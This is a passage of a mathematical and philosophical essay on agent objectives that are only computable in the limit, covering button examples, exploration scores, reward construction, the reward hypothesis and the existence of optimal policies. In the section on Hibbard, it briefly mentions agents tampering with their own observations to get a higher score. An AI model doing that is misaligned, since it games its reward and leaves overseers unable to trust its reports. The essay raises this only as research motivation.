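The review mentioned above accepts Demski's complaint that an agent whose utility function took quarks as its input would have to rebuild the function whenever its theory of physics changed. But the reviewer thinks that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offers only a hint of a solution. A full solution would need a language for the propositions, a rule for updating their desirabilities and theorems about how the resulting agent behaves. The reviewer also points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, which addresses the same problem and keeps a utility function, although it replaces ordinary expectations with another kind. So this problem gives us no particular reason to want uncomputable objectives.

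The reviewer doubts that we need objectives more general than computable ones, distrusts generalisation for its own sake, and would rather understand the simplest interesting case first. The theory of rational agents is far from complete even for computable objectives. This is a sensible argument about what to work on, but it doesn't show that someone with the button preference is confused.

The button is an artificial example, and the things people care about may not have the same structure. A question from an online discussion of the procrastination paradox is a better test. If one wonderful civilisation lasts forever, and another is just as good until it dies out after t steps, is there any t for which the second is almost as good as the first?

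Someone who thinks a civilisation that lasts long enough is almost as good as one that lasts forever, however strictly we read "almost", can have a computable objective. For example, a civilisation that lasts t centuries could score t/(t + 1), and one that lasts forever could score 1. A million years then scores 0.9999. Someone who disagrees might give at most 1/2 to any civilisation that ends, however late, and 1 to one that never ends. No program can compute that objective, because the score jumps between histories that end very late and the one that never ends.

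One reply is that endless histories are too improbable to worry about, and that many methods of reasoning break down on infinite problems anyway. Whether this reply works depends on the agent's beliefs. Suppose extinction has at least a one in a million chance of happening in every century, whatever the agent does. Then the probability of lasting forever is 0 under every policy, and changing the endless history's score from 1 to 1/2 wouldn't change the value of any policy. But suppose the risk is 1% in the first century and the agent can halve it in each century after that. Then the civilisation can last forever with a probability of about 98%, and the same change in score would greatly reduce the value of the policy that achieves this. An agent that gives some credence to the second case can't dismiss the question.

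A commenter on Demski's post proposed a middle position, that computability is too strong a requirement and approximability from below is about right. In the commenter's example, which is much like the halting objective, you are about to see the source code of a running machine, and you gain 2 units of utility if it eventually halts.

An objective can penalise halting as well as reward it, and then it is approximable from above rather than below. The same is true of requiring a civilisation to last forever or a lamp never to fail. A rule that accepts only objectives approximable from below would therefore let us reward an agent for achieving something once, as with the button, but not for preserving something forever. Anyone who wants to reward both has to accept at least some limit-computable objectives, whose estimates can move in both directions.

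The same commenter suggested that judging an outcome should be easy, and that the hard part should be finding out which actions lead to it. A Go player can see who has won a finished game without being able to find the winning move in an unfinished one. This view fits the halting machine well, because we can treat "halts" and "runs forever" as the outcomes, score them 2 and 0, and leave only the prediction of which will happen as the hard part. It does not fit the button, because a run without a press never reaches an end at which anyone could judge it.

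### Exploration

A theorem from October 2026 provides an example that was not contrived to be awkward. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) ask how to score a policy by what it lets the agent find out. The agent does not know which of several possible worlds it is in, where a world is a rule for how the environment responds to actions.

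They first define when one policy explores at least as well as another. Let K(π, t) stand for the histories that policy π produces in t steps, with one probability distribution for each possible world. Suppose we try to turn those histories into imitations of what a different policy ρ would have produced in n steps. We may use a randomised procedure, but it must be the same in every world, and it does not get to know which world is the real one. Let δ be the smallest error we can guarantee in the worst world, where the error is the largest difference in the probability of any event. Then

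π ⪰ ρ if, for every n, the error δ(K(π, t), K(ρ, n)) can be made as small as we like by taking t large enough.

This relation is a preorder, which means that every policy is at least as good as itself and that the relation is transitive. Two different policies can tie, and some pairs may not be comparable. Because the definition sets no deadline, π and ρ tie even if π gathers the same evidence as ρ a thousand years later.

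A score J for policies is weakly monotone if π ⪰ ρ always implies J(π) ≥ J(ρ). It is strictly monotone if, in addition, J(π) > J(ρ) whenever π ⪰ ρ but not ρ ⪰ π. Viteri and colleagues prove that a strictly monotone score between 0 and 1 exists whenever there are finitely many actions and observations. They then prove, using only two very simple worlds, that no program can evaluate such a score in general.

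The worlds differ in one hidden bit. In both, the action WAIT returns 0, and the action REVEAL returns the bit. Let W be the policy that always waits, and R the policy that reveals at the first step and then waits. For any program e, let πₑ be the policy that simulates e for t steps of computation at each step t. If e has halted by then and πₑ has not yet chosen REVEAL, it chooses REVEAL. Otherwise it waits. Each decision takes a finite amount of computation, so πₑ is computable whether or not e ever halts.

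If e never halts, πₑ is the same policy as W. If e halts after five steps, πₑ waits four times and then reveals. From then on, its history contains the bit, which is enough to work out what R would have seen. We can imitate πₑ from R's history in the same way, so the two policies tie, and a weakly monotone score must give them the same number. Therefore J(πₑ) equals J(R) if e halts and J(W) if it doesn't.

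Now suppose that J(R) > J(W) and that some program could compute J to any requested accuracy for every computable policy. We could evaluate R and W accurately enough to establish a gap between them, and then evaluate πₑ to within a quarter of that gap. We could then decide whether e halts, for any e, which is impossible.

REVEAL works like a button in this pair of worlds, and the probability that a policy ever reveals the bit is one of the scores that the theorem covers. Histories in the two worlds differ only if they contain a reveal, so a policy that can imitate another must be at least as likely to reveal. The probability of revealing equals the policy's value under the objective "REVEAL is chosen at some time".

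The theorem rules out a uniform stopping rule, meaning a single method that takes any computable policy and any desired accuracy, and always stops with an estimate that accurate. Viteri and colleagues point out that it does not rule out computing rising lower bounds on the score. For the score just described, a program can print the probability that the policy has revealed the bit by step t. If e halts after five steps, the program prints 0 four times and 1 from then on. If e never halts, it prints 0 forever.

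The theorem also doesn't prevent us from finding a good policy. In these two worlds, we can see that revealing at once is best without evaluating any πₑ. A discounted reward for revealing the bit would be computable and would also make R optimal. But it would rank πₑ below R even though both gather the same evidence, so it would not be weakly monotone.

Discounting can also change which policy scores highest. Suppose the first action commits the agent either to learning one bit immediately or to learning both that bit and a second one after ten steps. The second choice yields strictly more evidence, but with a discount factor of 0.9 its two bits are worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, while the single early bit is worth 1. A factor above about 0.933 would make the second choice worth more, but for any fixed factor below 1, a long enough delay would again favor the single early bit.

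But removing the discount can make matters worse. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, an alarm either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent can either inspect the alarm, which reveals whether it will ever ring, or play with a display that gives no information about the alarm. Whichever it chooses, the agent will hear the alarm if it rings. The agent's prior gives probability 1/2 to "never", 1/4 to the first possible moment, 1/8 to the next, and so on.

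Inspection is strictly better under the preorder, because any finite silence is consistent with both an alarm that never rings and one that rings later. But the total expected information is two bits for every policy, because a later alarm becomes less probable as the silence continues. An agent that maximises the undiscounted total is therefore indifferent between inspecting and playing. With any discount, it strictly prefers to inspect, because inspecting provides the information sooner.

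## How can an objective verified only in the limit be paid out as rewards?

We can turn any objective that is approximable from below into a stream of rewards that add up to the score. Objectives in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, usually take this form. For the button objective, the agent receives a reward of 1 at the first press and 0 at every other step. In general, the agent receives a reward whenever its guaranteed score rises.

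### Paying for each rise in the floor

Suppose a program approximates the objective u from below. After t steps of a history, we run the program for t units of computing time, in which it can read at most the first t symbols. Let φ(t) be the highest number it has printed by then, or 0 if it has printed nothing. The program would print the same numbers on every history that begins with these t symbols, so all of those histories score at least φ(t). With φ(0) = 0, the reward at step t is

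r(t) = φ(t) − φ(t − 1).

Since φ never falls, no reward is negative. The first T rewards sum to φ(T) because the intermediate terms cancel. The agent has therefore never received more than its history is already certain to score, and we never have to take any reward back. As T grows, φ(T) rises to u(h), so the undiscounted total equals the objective.

The same holds for expected scores. Because the payments are non-negative, the expected score is the sum of the expected payments. An agent that presses the button with probability 1/10 at every step expects 0.1 at step 1, 0.09 at step 2, 0.081 at step 3 and so on. These add up to 1, which is the policy's value.

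The program's floor can lag behind the best possible one. With the halting objective, for example, the first ten steps determine the score, but the reward arrives only when our simulation reaches the halt. *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues, 2011) shows that the best floor, the lowest score among all continuations, is approximable from below, and notes that delaying its increases makes it computable. The delay does not change an undiscounted total. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with a discount the terms no longer cancel exactly.

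Conversely, suppose a program computes a non-negative payment from the first t steps of any history, and the payments on each history never add up to more than 1. The running totals are computable, never fall and converge to the full total, so the full total can be approximated from below. (If the program can only approximate each payment, we subtract 2⁻ᵗ from a running total that is accurate to within 2⁻ᵗ, and keep the highest result so far.) Bienvenu and colleagues state both directions together: the functions approximable from below are the sums of computable series of non-negative functions, each of which depends only on a finite initial part of the history.

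We can know how to compute every reward and still not know the total. In the button example, after any number of steps without a press, we may still have a reward of 1 left to give.

### Paying for a shorter description

Suppose an agent has a 1,000-bit file and publishes descriptions of it, which are programs that print the file and stop. The agent's score is the number of bits saved by the shortest description it ever publishes, divided by 1,000 to give a value between 0 and 1. We run each published program and give a reward only once it has printed the file.

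The agent first publishes a description of 700 bits and receives a reward of 300. Later it publishes one of 640 bits and receives another 60, for a total of 360. A description of 650 bits would now earn nothing. Calculating each new reward requires storing only the length of the shortest description so far.

Nobody can certify that 640 bits is the final score, for two reasons. First, a shorter description may exist. We could try to rule this out by running all programs shorter than 640 bits in parallel and crossing off those that stop with the wrong output, but some would run forever, and we could not cross those off by waiting. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) notes that there is no general way to find the shortest program that computes given data. Second, the score depends on what the agent publishes. Even if an oracle told us that the shortest description has 500 bits,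 we would still not know whether the agent will ever publish it.

The Hutter Prize, a real contest, pays for the same kind of progress in compressing a 1 GB file of Wikipedia text. *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists a record of about 110 MB and total payments of €29,945. An entry that is x% better than the record earns x% of the prize, according to *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*.

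The terms do not cancel under this percentage rule. With a prize of 1,000 for our small file, an agent that went straight from 1,000 to 640 bits would earn 360. If it went to 700 bits first, it would earn 300 for that step and about 86 for the next, or 386 in total. It could earn up to about 446 by releasing the same improvement in many tiny steps. Under r(t) = φ(t) − φ(t − 1), it earns 360 however many steps it takes.

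Schmidhuber proposes a similar reward for curiosity, proportional to the number of bits an agent saves when it learns to compress its own history better. Because this history keeps growing, *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) specifies that the old and new compressors must be tested on the same data. Suppose the old compressor needs 700 bits for yesterday's history and 780 for today's, while the new one needs 700 for today's. The improvement is 80 bits, but comparing yesterday's 700 with today's 700 would show none. Because each comparison uses a longer history, these rewards do not generally add up to the score of one fixed file.

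Engineers use the cancelling construction in finite tasks. In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) reward the agent at each step with the change in the objective, and they extend the state it sees with the information needed to compute that change. If the objective is the best result so far, the reward is max(0, new result − previous best), and the added information is the previous best. They prove that every policy's expected total reward then equals its expected score under the original objective.

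An agent may need the extra information to choose well. In one example, the agent receives a random first reward, chooses an action, receives a second reward, and is scored on the lower of the two. The best action depends on the first reward, and earlier methods failed because they left it out of the state.

### Deductions and reversals

For an objective that is approximable from above, we give the agent the full reward at the start and deduct from it later. If ψ(t) is the lowest upper bound on the score found by step t, with ψ(0) = 1, the agent receives 1 before the first step and loses ψ(t − 1) − ψ(t) at step t. If the objective is "the lamp never fails", the agent keeps the 1 for as long as the lamp burns and loses it at the first failure. Non-negative rewards alone cannot work here, because the guaranteed score stays at 0 however long the lamp burns.

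In a simulated moon landing, Nägele and colleagues penalised the spacecraft for its highest speed. Whenever it exceeded its previous top speed, they deducted the increase, multiplied by a constant, from the agent's reward. Their agents achieved a better trade-off between top speed and the other landing rewards than agents penalised for the sum of squared speeds.

For a limit-computable objective, later rewards must be able to cancel earlier ones. If v(t) is the program's estimate at step t and v(0) = 0, the agent receives v(t) − v(t − 1) at that step. For "pressed exactly once", the agent receives 1 at the first press, −1 at the second, and 0 at every other step. On the history 0 0 1 0 1 0, the rewards are 0, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0. Conversely, if a program computes the rewards and their running total converges on every history, its limit is limit-computable by definition.

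Reversible payments have to be added in the order they are made. The earlier objective counts up to n presses after a first press at step n, and scores 1 when the count is odd. Suppose the agent picks n with probability 1/(n(n + 1)) and presses at every step from n onwards. The estimate then changes n times, so the expected number of payments and reversals is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which is infinite. This means we can't find the policy's value by subtracting the total expected losses from the total expected gains. But the running total always lies between 0 and 1, so its expectation converges to the policy's value.

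"Pressed infinitely often" has no such scheme, because converging totals would make the objective limit-computable, and more computing power does not remove that obstacle.

If we allow infinite totals, we can give a reward of 1 for every press and never take it back. The total is then infinite exactly when the agent presses infinitely often. Bienvenu and colleagues use such a sum in the theory of randomness, where an infinite total marks a sequence as non-random. The sum is much less useful for comparing policies. Suppose one policy has a 0.001 chance of pressing at every step and a 0.999 chance of never pressing, while another is certain to press forever. Both have an infinite expected total, but the objective values them at 0.001 and 1.

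### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out to find exactly what this assumes. They start with preferences between probability distributions over finite histories. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, there is a utility u for finite histories, and the reward for adding a step x to history h can be u(hx) − u(h). When these rewards are summed, the intermediate utilities cancel, as before. They say the hypothesis then holds trivially, but warn that a bounded agent may be unable to compute such a reward because it can depend on the whole history.

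They then ask when a Markov reward is enough, meaning one that depends only on the latest action and observation. Each kind of step x has a reward r(x) and a discount γ(x) between 0 and 1 for everything that follows. The utility must satisfy

u(xh) = r(x) + γ(x)u(h),

where xh is the history h with x placed in front. Bowling and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when the preferences satisfy one further axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting x in front of any two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by the same factor, γ(x).

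The button objective passes this test. A press has reward 1 and discount 0, so nothing afterwards counts, and a step without a press has reward 0 and discount 1. "Pressed exactly once" fails. A history with no presses and one with two presses both score 0, but adding a press at the start changes their scores to 1 and 0, and no factor turns a difference of 0 into a difference of 1. The file example also fails. Publishing a 700-bit description first reduces the gap between publishing nothing and publishing 640 bits from 360 to 60, and the gap between nothing and 800 bits from 200 to 0, so no single factor fits both. We can still use the payment construction for both failing objectives if we remember earlier events.

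For endless runs, Bowling and colleagues prefer one policy to another if, from some step on, its distribution over histories so far is always at least as good as the other's. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that preferences may oscillate for a long time before they settle, and that this rule is only one natural choice. The rule also breaks some ties between policies that the objective values equally. Pressing at step 1 and pressing with probability 1/10 at every step both have value 1 under the button objective. But after n steps the second policy has pressed with probability only 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so the rule strictly prefers the first.

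Ranking policies by the probability that they press infinitely often satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for distributions over infinite histories, but no rewards with converging totals add up to that objective. The reward hypothesis is therefore false for goals of this kind if each history's rewards must add up to its score. Bowling and colleagues avoid this counterexample by basing preferences on finite histories.

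Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object to the conditions themselves because these exclude goals that are sensitive to risk and goals with values that cannot be compared, as some philosophers think happiness and justice cannot. The payment construction does not answer this objection, because it starts from an objective that already gives every history a number and ranks policies by the expected value of that number.

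### Hibbard's requirement

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, requires utility functions to be finitely computable. He is concerned about agents that tamper with their own observations to get a higher score. He proposes that the agent learn a model of its environment and calculate utility from that model. He argues that this is practical only if the calculation finishes.

That requirement limits which models the agent can use. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, weighs all the programs consistent with its history, and no finite computation can produce that model. Hibbard suggests using a prior that also penalises slow programs, or finite models such as Markov decision processes, which describe how actions change the probabilities of a system's states. He also accepts a good approximate model where no known algorithm finds the best one. He proves that utility is a finitely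 computable function of the history if the model is finite and the procedure for finding the things named in the utility function always halts.

The histories in this proof are finite. Hibbard's agent assigns a utility to the history at each step and maximises a discounted sum of these utilities, so each utility acts as a reward. The button rewards meet his requirement, since a program can always check whether the latest step contains the first press. One agent he describes, following Orseau and Ring, receives 1 when it reaches its goal and 0 at every other step, with weights that halve at each step into the future. Apart from those weights, this agent's rewards express the button objective.

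## When does a best policy exist?

A best policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds. Some objectives have no best policy, even though every policy has a definite value. The agent can then only approach a limit it can't reach. The button objective and the rising button objective differ in this way.

### Two buttons

Under the button objective, every policy that is certain to press eventually is a best policy. At each step before pressing, the agent can correctly reason that it can wait, because pressing later would still score 1. But if it always acts on this reasoning, it never presses and scores 0.

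Under the rising button objective, a first press at step 10 scores 0.9 and one at step 11 scores about 0.909. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the agent should certainly press eventually, but pressing one step later is always better. Randomising doesn't help. If a policy first presses at step t with probability pₜ, its value is the sum of pₜ(1 − 1/t) over all t. This sum is below 1 because the probabilities add up to at most 1 and each is multiplied by a number below 1. Pressing late enough brings the value as close to 1 as we like, so for every policy there is a better one.

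Pressing at any step t ≥ 1/ε falls short of 1 by at most ε, so it is ε-optimal. For example, pressing at step 100 is within 0.01 of the limit. Every bounded objective has ε-optimal policies for every ε > 0, because the values of its policies have a least upper bound. A best policy exists exactly when some policy reaches that bound.

### The existence theorem

A best policy exists in every environment if the agent has finitely many actions and finitely many possible observations at each step, and the objective is upper semicontinuous, meaning that scores near a given history may jump down but not up. All continuous objectives are upper semicontinuous. The environment gives the probability of each observation after each history and action, and it need not be computable.

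We only have to consider deterministic policies. A randomised policy could make all its random choices in advance, one for each finite history, and then follow the resulting deterministic policy. Its value is therefore an average of the values of deterministic policies and can't exceed their least upper bound, which we call V*.

We start with an infinite list of deterministic policies whose values approach V*, and construct a policy π* using the repeated choice behind König's lemma. We fix a first action, then a response to every one-step history, and so on, each time making a choice that infinitely many of the remaining policies share. For every n, infinitely many policies on the list act exactly as π* does for the first n steps.

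It remains to show that π* has value V*. Let the ceiling of a history after n steps be the least upper bound on the scores of all continuations of those n steps. The ceiling never rises as the history grows, and by upper semicontinuity it converges to the history's score. The policies on the list that agree with π* for n steps produce the same first n steps with the same probabilities, so they have the same expected ceiling as π*. Their values can't exceed this expected ceiling, and their values approach V*, so for every n the expected ceiling of π* is at least V*. As n grows, the expected ceiling of π* converges to its expected score, so the value of π* is at least V*, and π* is a best policy.

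If we apply this argument to the rising button and list the policies "press at step 1", "press at step 2" and so on, π* is the policy that never presses. Its ceiling is 1 after every finite number of steps, but its score is 0, so the last step of the proof fails. We could repair the proof by giving the never-pressed history a score of 1. The objective would then be continuous, but the best policy would be never to press, so this repair doesn't help if we want the button pressed.

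Wyeth and Hutter use compactness and continuity in the same way to show that their generalised version of AIXI has a best policy. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after finitely many steps, so Wyeth and Hutter also assign scores to histories that end, and require those scores to fit continuously with the scores of histories that don't.

The theorem requires finitely many actions. Suppose the agent names a positive whole number n at step 1 and scores 1 − 1/n. A program can compute the score from the first symbol, so the objective is continuous, but there is no best number to name. If the agent instead has to write the number one stroke at a time and mark where it ends, it needs only two actions. But an agent that never stops writing scores 0, so the objective is now discontinuous in the same way as in the rising button example. The proof can be adapted to allow infinitely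 many possible observations. We can list all finite histories and fix the response to one at a time, and the rest of the proof needs only small changes.

### Approximation from above and from below

Every objective that is approximable from above is upper semicontinuous, so it has a best policy whenever the agent has finitely many actions. For example, some policy for maintaining a lamp maximizes the probability that the lamp never fails, however complicated the choices involved.

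Objectives approximable from below, such as the rising button, are not guaranteed to have a best policy. Even a yes-or-no objective of this kind can lack one if the environment involves chance. Suppose the objective is "the lamp lights at some time", the agent can try the switch only once, and a try at step t works with probability 1 − 1/t. Trying one step later always gives a higher probability of success, so no policy is best.

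An objective can have a best policy even if it is not limit-computable. One example is "the button is pressed infinitely often", which an agent that controls the button can achieve by pressing it at every step.

The same asymmetry appears in dynamic programming, which finds good policies by calculating how much value is still available in each situation. An objective approximable from below can be written as a series of non-negative rewards, and one approximable from above as an initial payment followed by deductions. Blackwell's *Positive dynamic programming* (1967) covers problems with no negative rewards, and Strauch's *Negative dynamic programming* (1966) covers those with no positive rewards. Hordijk's *Convergent Dynamic Programming* allows both signs but requires the expected total of the rewards' absolute values to be finite under each policy. Some limit-computable objectives fail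 this requirement because the absolute values of their payments and reversals can have an infinite expected total.

Planning one step at a time can fail in different ways in the positive and negative cases. A policy is conserving if none of its steps lowers the best value still available, on average over what the environment may do. With finitely many actions, at least one always conserves value. If the objective is approximable from above, every conserving policy is a best policy. The available value never exceeds the current upper bound, and these bounds converge to the actual score, so a conserving policy's average score equals the best value available at the start.

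With non-negative rewards, the agent can conserve value forever without collecting it. Under the button objective, always waiting is a conserving policy because the available value is 1 at every step, but this policy scores 0. Here the agent must also check that its policy collects the available value.

A problem with finitely many states and actions has a best policy even when its rewards are non-negative and undiscounted, provided that expected totals are bounded and that the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states depend only on the current state and action. By a standard result, for any discount factor γ below 1, some best policy always takes the same action in the same state. There are only finitely many policies like this (1,024 if there are ten states and two actions), so in any sequence of discount factors approaching 1, one of them must be best infinitely often. At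 each of those factors, this policy's discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's. As γ approaches 1, discounted values rise to the undiscounted totals, so this policy's total is also at least as high as any other's.

The button objective needs only two states, pressed and not pressed. In the not-pressed state, the agent either always presses, for a value of 1, or always waits, for a value of 0. Comparing these two policies shows that it should press, although checking each step for lost value would not show this. The rising button objective needs infinitely many states, one for each step, because the reward for pressing depends on the step number.

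### A chance that everything ends

Now suppose there is a 2% chance at each step, including the first, that everything ends before the agent can act. If this happens before the agent has pressed the rising button, the agent scores 0. The policy of pressing at step t then has value 0.98ᵗ(1 − 1/t).

| First press planned for step | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 20 | 50 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
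| Chance of getting there | 0.960 | 0.904 | 0.868 | 0.851 | 0.834 | 0.668 | 0.364 | – |
| Score on pressing | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.857 | 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.950 | 0.980 | – |
| Value | 0.4802 | 0.7231 | 0.7441 | 0.7444 | 0.7411 | 0.6342 | 0.3569 | 0 |

The best policy is to press at step 8, with a value of about 0.744. Pressing at step t + 1 is better than pressing at step t if 0.98 × t/(t + 1) is greater than (t − 1)/t, which simplifies to 0.02t² < 1. This is true up to t = 7 and false from t = 8. If the chance of ending at each step is p, the agent should press at the first step t for which t² is at least 1/p. If p is one in a million, that is step 1,000, and the value is about 0.998.

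The objective is still discontinuous at the endless history without a press, but that history now has probability 0 whatever the agent does. The existence proof still works because it only requires the ceiling to converge to the score with probability 1. The factor 0.98ᵗ comes from the agent's beliefs about the world and doesn't change the objective, although it looks like a discount.

However, a best policy exists only if the agent gives the danger a high enough probability. Suppose it gives probability q to a world with no danger and 1 − q to the world with a 2% chance of ending at each step. Pressing at step t then has value (1 − 1/t)(q + (1 − q)0.98ᵗ). If q is 1/2, the best step is 11, with a value of about 0.819. As t grows, the value approaches q. If q is more than about 94.7%, no step reaches that limit, so the agent again has no best policy, even though it thinks the danger may be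 real.

*An optimal stopping paradox*, an online post, describes a company whose value at time t is βt and whose chance of surviving until then is e^(−αt). Waiting for a short time d adds βd to the company's value but carries a risk of about αd of losing βt, so waiting is worthwhile only until t = 1/α, which is 50 steps if α is 0.02. The post argues instead that an owner who waits at the start will wait forever, because the owner faces exactly the same problem at every moment. But the problem changes, because the owner has more to lose as the company grows.

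With compound growth, however, there may be no best time to stop. If an investment has a 2% chance of vanishing at each step and otherwise grows by 3%, waiting one more step multiplies its expected value by 1.03 × 0.98, or about 1.009, so it is always better to wait another step. This requires an objective with no upper limit, because a bounded one can't keep growing by 3%.

### The wine and the charitable trust

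Philosophers have discussed the same difficulty without mentioning policies or rewards. In a 1983 article, John Pollock imagined EverBetter Wine, which improves forever, and asked when we should drink it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the puzzle. If the wine's quality after t years is 1 − 1/t, the puzzle is the same as the rising button example.

Pollock later argued in *Against Optimality* that rational planning in general can't be a search for the best plan. Suppose a robot has to deliver a document to one of two offices, and delivering it to the first is easier. The plan "deliver it to the second office and then recharge the battery" may still be worth more than "deliver it to the first office". We can then beat that plan by adding the recharge to the easier delivery, and so on. Pollock concludes that almost every plan has a better competitor. He proposes "locally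 global planning", in which the agent adopts small plans and judges them by how much they improve its plans as a whole.

That is sensible advice for the robot, which can deliver the document now and plan the recharge later, but it doesn't help with the wine. If the current plan is to open the bottle in year 10, changing it to year 11 is an improvement, and the same is true every year after that, so an agent that accepts every improvement it finds will never drink the wine.

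*When to terminate a charitable trust?* (Landesman, 1995) raises a similar problem for utilitarians who want to maximise total human welfare. A trust fund grows over time, and there will always be people in need. Whatever date the trustees choose for spending the money, they could help more people by waiting longer. *The philanthropist's paradox* describes a donor who tells the executors to keep investing until the money will do as much good as possible. There is no best date, so executors who follow the instruction never spend anything.

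Clark (2012), in *Paradoxes from A to Z*, recommends satisficing, or choosing an option that is good enough. The usual way to satisfice is to take the first acceptable option, but Clark thinks this would end the trust too soon. He assumes that the fund grows faster than famine and poverty, so that it will one day be large enough to eliminate them. He would spend it then. He admits that the trustees could do further good by waiting longer, but thinks it defensible to stop once the trust has achieved its purpose.

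The date may be very far away. Suppose a fund of 1 million grows by 5% a year, and the cost of ending poverty is 1 billion and grows by 3%. The fund can cover the cost after about 360 years. If it also has a 2% chance each year of being lost to war, fraud or inflation, the probability that it lasts that long is less than one in a thousand. Clark's answer also depends on the trust's purpose being one that can be completed. Drinking the wine has no point of completion, so a drinker who satisfices has to make up a standard.

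### Binding oneself

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne give the most detailed treatment in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003). In one of their puzzles, God offers a man in Purgatory the same deal every evening: two extra days in Heaven later if he first spends an extra day in Hell. He always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell. They attribute this to his judging each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

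Their harder puzzle, Satan's Apple, removes that mistake. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes, but she has to leave the Garden if she takes infinitely many. She cares most about staying, and after that about eating as much apple as possible. Suppose staying is worth 2/3, the whole apple is worth 1/3, and piece n is a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the apple. Taking nothing scores 2/3, taking only the first ten pieces scores about 0.9997, and taking everything scores 1/3. Taking any particular piece raises her score, whatever she does about the others, because one piece can't make a finite number infinite. If she follows this reasoning for every piece, she takes them all and has to leave the Garden.

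Arntzenius and colleagues first suppose that Eve decides about all the pieces at once. They argue that with infinitely many choices, rationality doesn't require her to take an option merely because it is better whatever else she does. She has no best selection and should take some very large finite number of pieces. They say much the same about choosing how long to live when longer is always better. If the benefit is bounded, they advise picking a large number of years. If it is unbounded, they can only rank the options, with two years better than one and three better than two.

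For bounded objectives, this amounts to recommending an ε-optimal policy. The choice of ε is arbitrary but matters little, because an agent that presses the rising button at step 1,000 loses at most 0.001. The advice helps much less with Landesman's trust, because the possible loss from choosing any particular date is unbounded.

If Eve decides about one piece at a time, the answer depends on whether she can bind herself. If she can irrevocably commit to taking the first million pieces and no more, she is in the same position as before. They hold that if she can't, and she is sure that no choice will influence her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece and lose the Garden. They attribute her loss to her inability to bind herself, not to irrationality. They also reject the reply that her sequence of choices is irrational as a whole. She only ever faces individual decisions,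 they argue, and a rule about the whole sequence would give her no reason to choose differently in any of them.

They apply the same view to Fred, who wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, and he says "0" every time. If he could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1", he was irrational not to do so. If he couldn't, none of his decisions was irrational. An agent that waits forever under the button objective is in a similar position, since no single delay makes it worse off. Someone choosing a policy for such an agent can compare whole policies in advance, as Eve does when she decides about all the pieces at once, so they don't have to settle this dispute.

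The rising button is worse than the apple for an agent that can't bind itself, because Eve gets a definite instruction and the button agent doesn't. The button agent should wait if it would press at some later step, and press now if it never would. It can't follow this rule at every step while correctly predicting its own behaviour. If it would press at step t, then it would never press after that. But then it should also press at step t + 1 if it got there, which is a contradiction. So it would never press at any step, but then the rule says it should press at step 1, which is also a contradiction.

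Binding also has to be reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with the point that tiny, independent lapses would ruin Eve's plan. If she has a one in ten million chance of taking each later piece despite her commitment, she will take infinitely many with probability 1. The same lapses would help with the rising button. An agent that intends to wait forever, but has a one in ten million chance of pressing by accident at each step, will eventually press with probability 1, and its expected score is about 0.999998. A smaller nonzero chance of an accident would give a higher expected score.

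## Can an agent compute what its policies are worth?

An agent that maximises its expected score needs to know the values of its policies, or at least which of two values is higher. If the objective is computable and the agent knows its environment, it can approximate a policy's value to any accuracy with a finite, though often enormous, calculation. For each accuracy there is a horizon H such that a weighted average over the finitely many histories of length H is close enough to the value. The button objective has no such horizon, and in general a program can find only lower bounds on a policy's value.

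Suppose the environment and the policy are both computable, so a program can find the probability of any finite history to any accuracy. Call a finite history a first-press history if the agent first presses at its last step. Every infinite history in which the agent presses begins with exactly one first-press history, so the policy's value is the sum of the probabilities of all first-press histories. The sum over those with at most t steps is the probability of a press by step t. This rises to the policy's value as t grows, so the value is approximable from below.

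The other grades also carry over from objectives to policy values. If a program approximates an objective from above, another can find falling upper bounds on the value of every computable policy. If the objective is limit-computable, we can average the program's stage-k estimates over all histories. Each estimate depends on a finite part of the history, so a program can compute the average. The estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the averages converge to the policy's value.

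### A computable process with an uncomputable value

After every step in the example from Demski's post, the agent could calculate the exact probability of an eventual press. A review of the post shows that this isn't always possible, even when the process behind the presses is computable.

We first draw a random program by tossing a fair coin repeatedly and having a universal machine read the results as its program. No complete program is the beginning of another, so a program of k bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The button is pressed at step n if the program halts after exactly n steps. An agent could follow this rule as its policy, since each decision requires only one more step of simulation.

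We can calculate the probability of a press by step n exactly by running the machine for n steps on every possible sequence of n tosses. If only two programs halt within 100 steps, one 2 bits long and the other 5 bits long, the probability of a press by step 100 is 1/4 + 1/32 = 9/32. The value of the policy is the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over all halting programs, where k is each program's length in bits. This sum is Chaitin's halting probability, usually written Ω.

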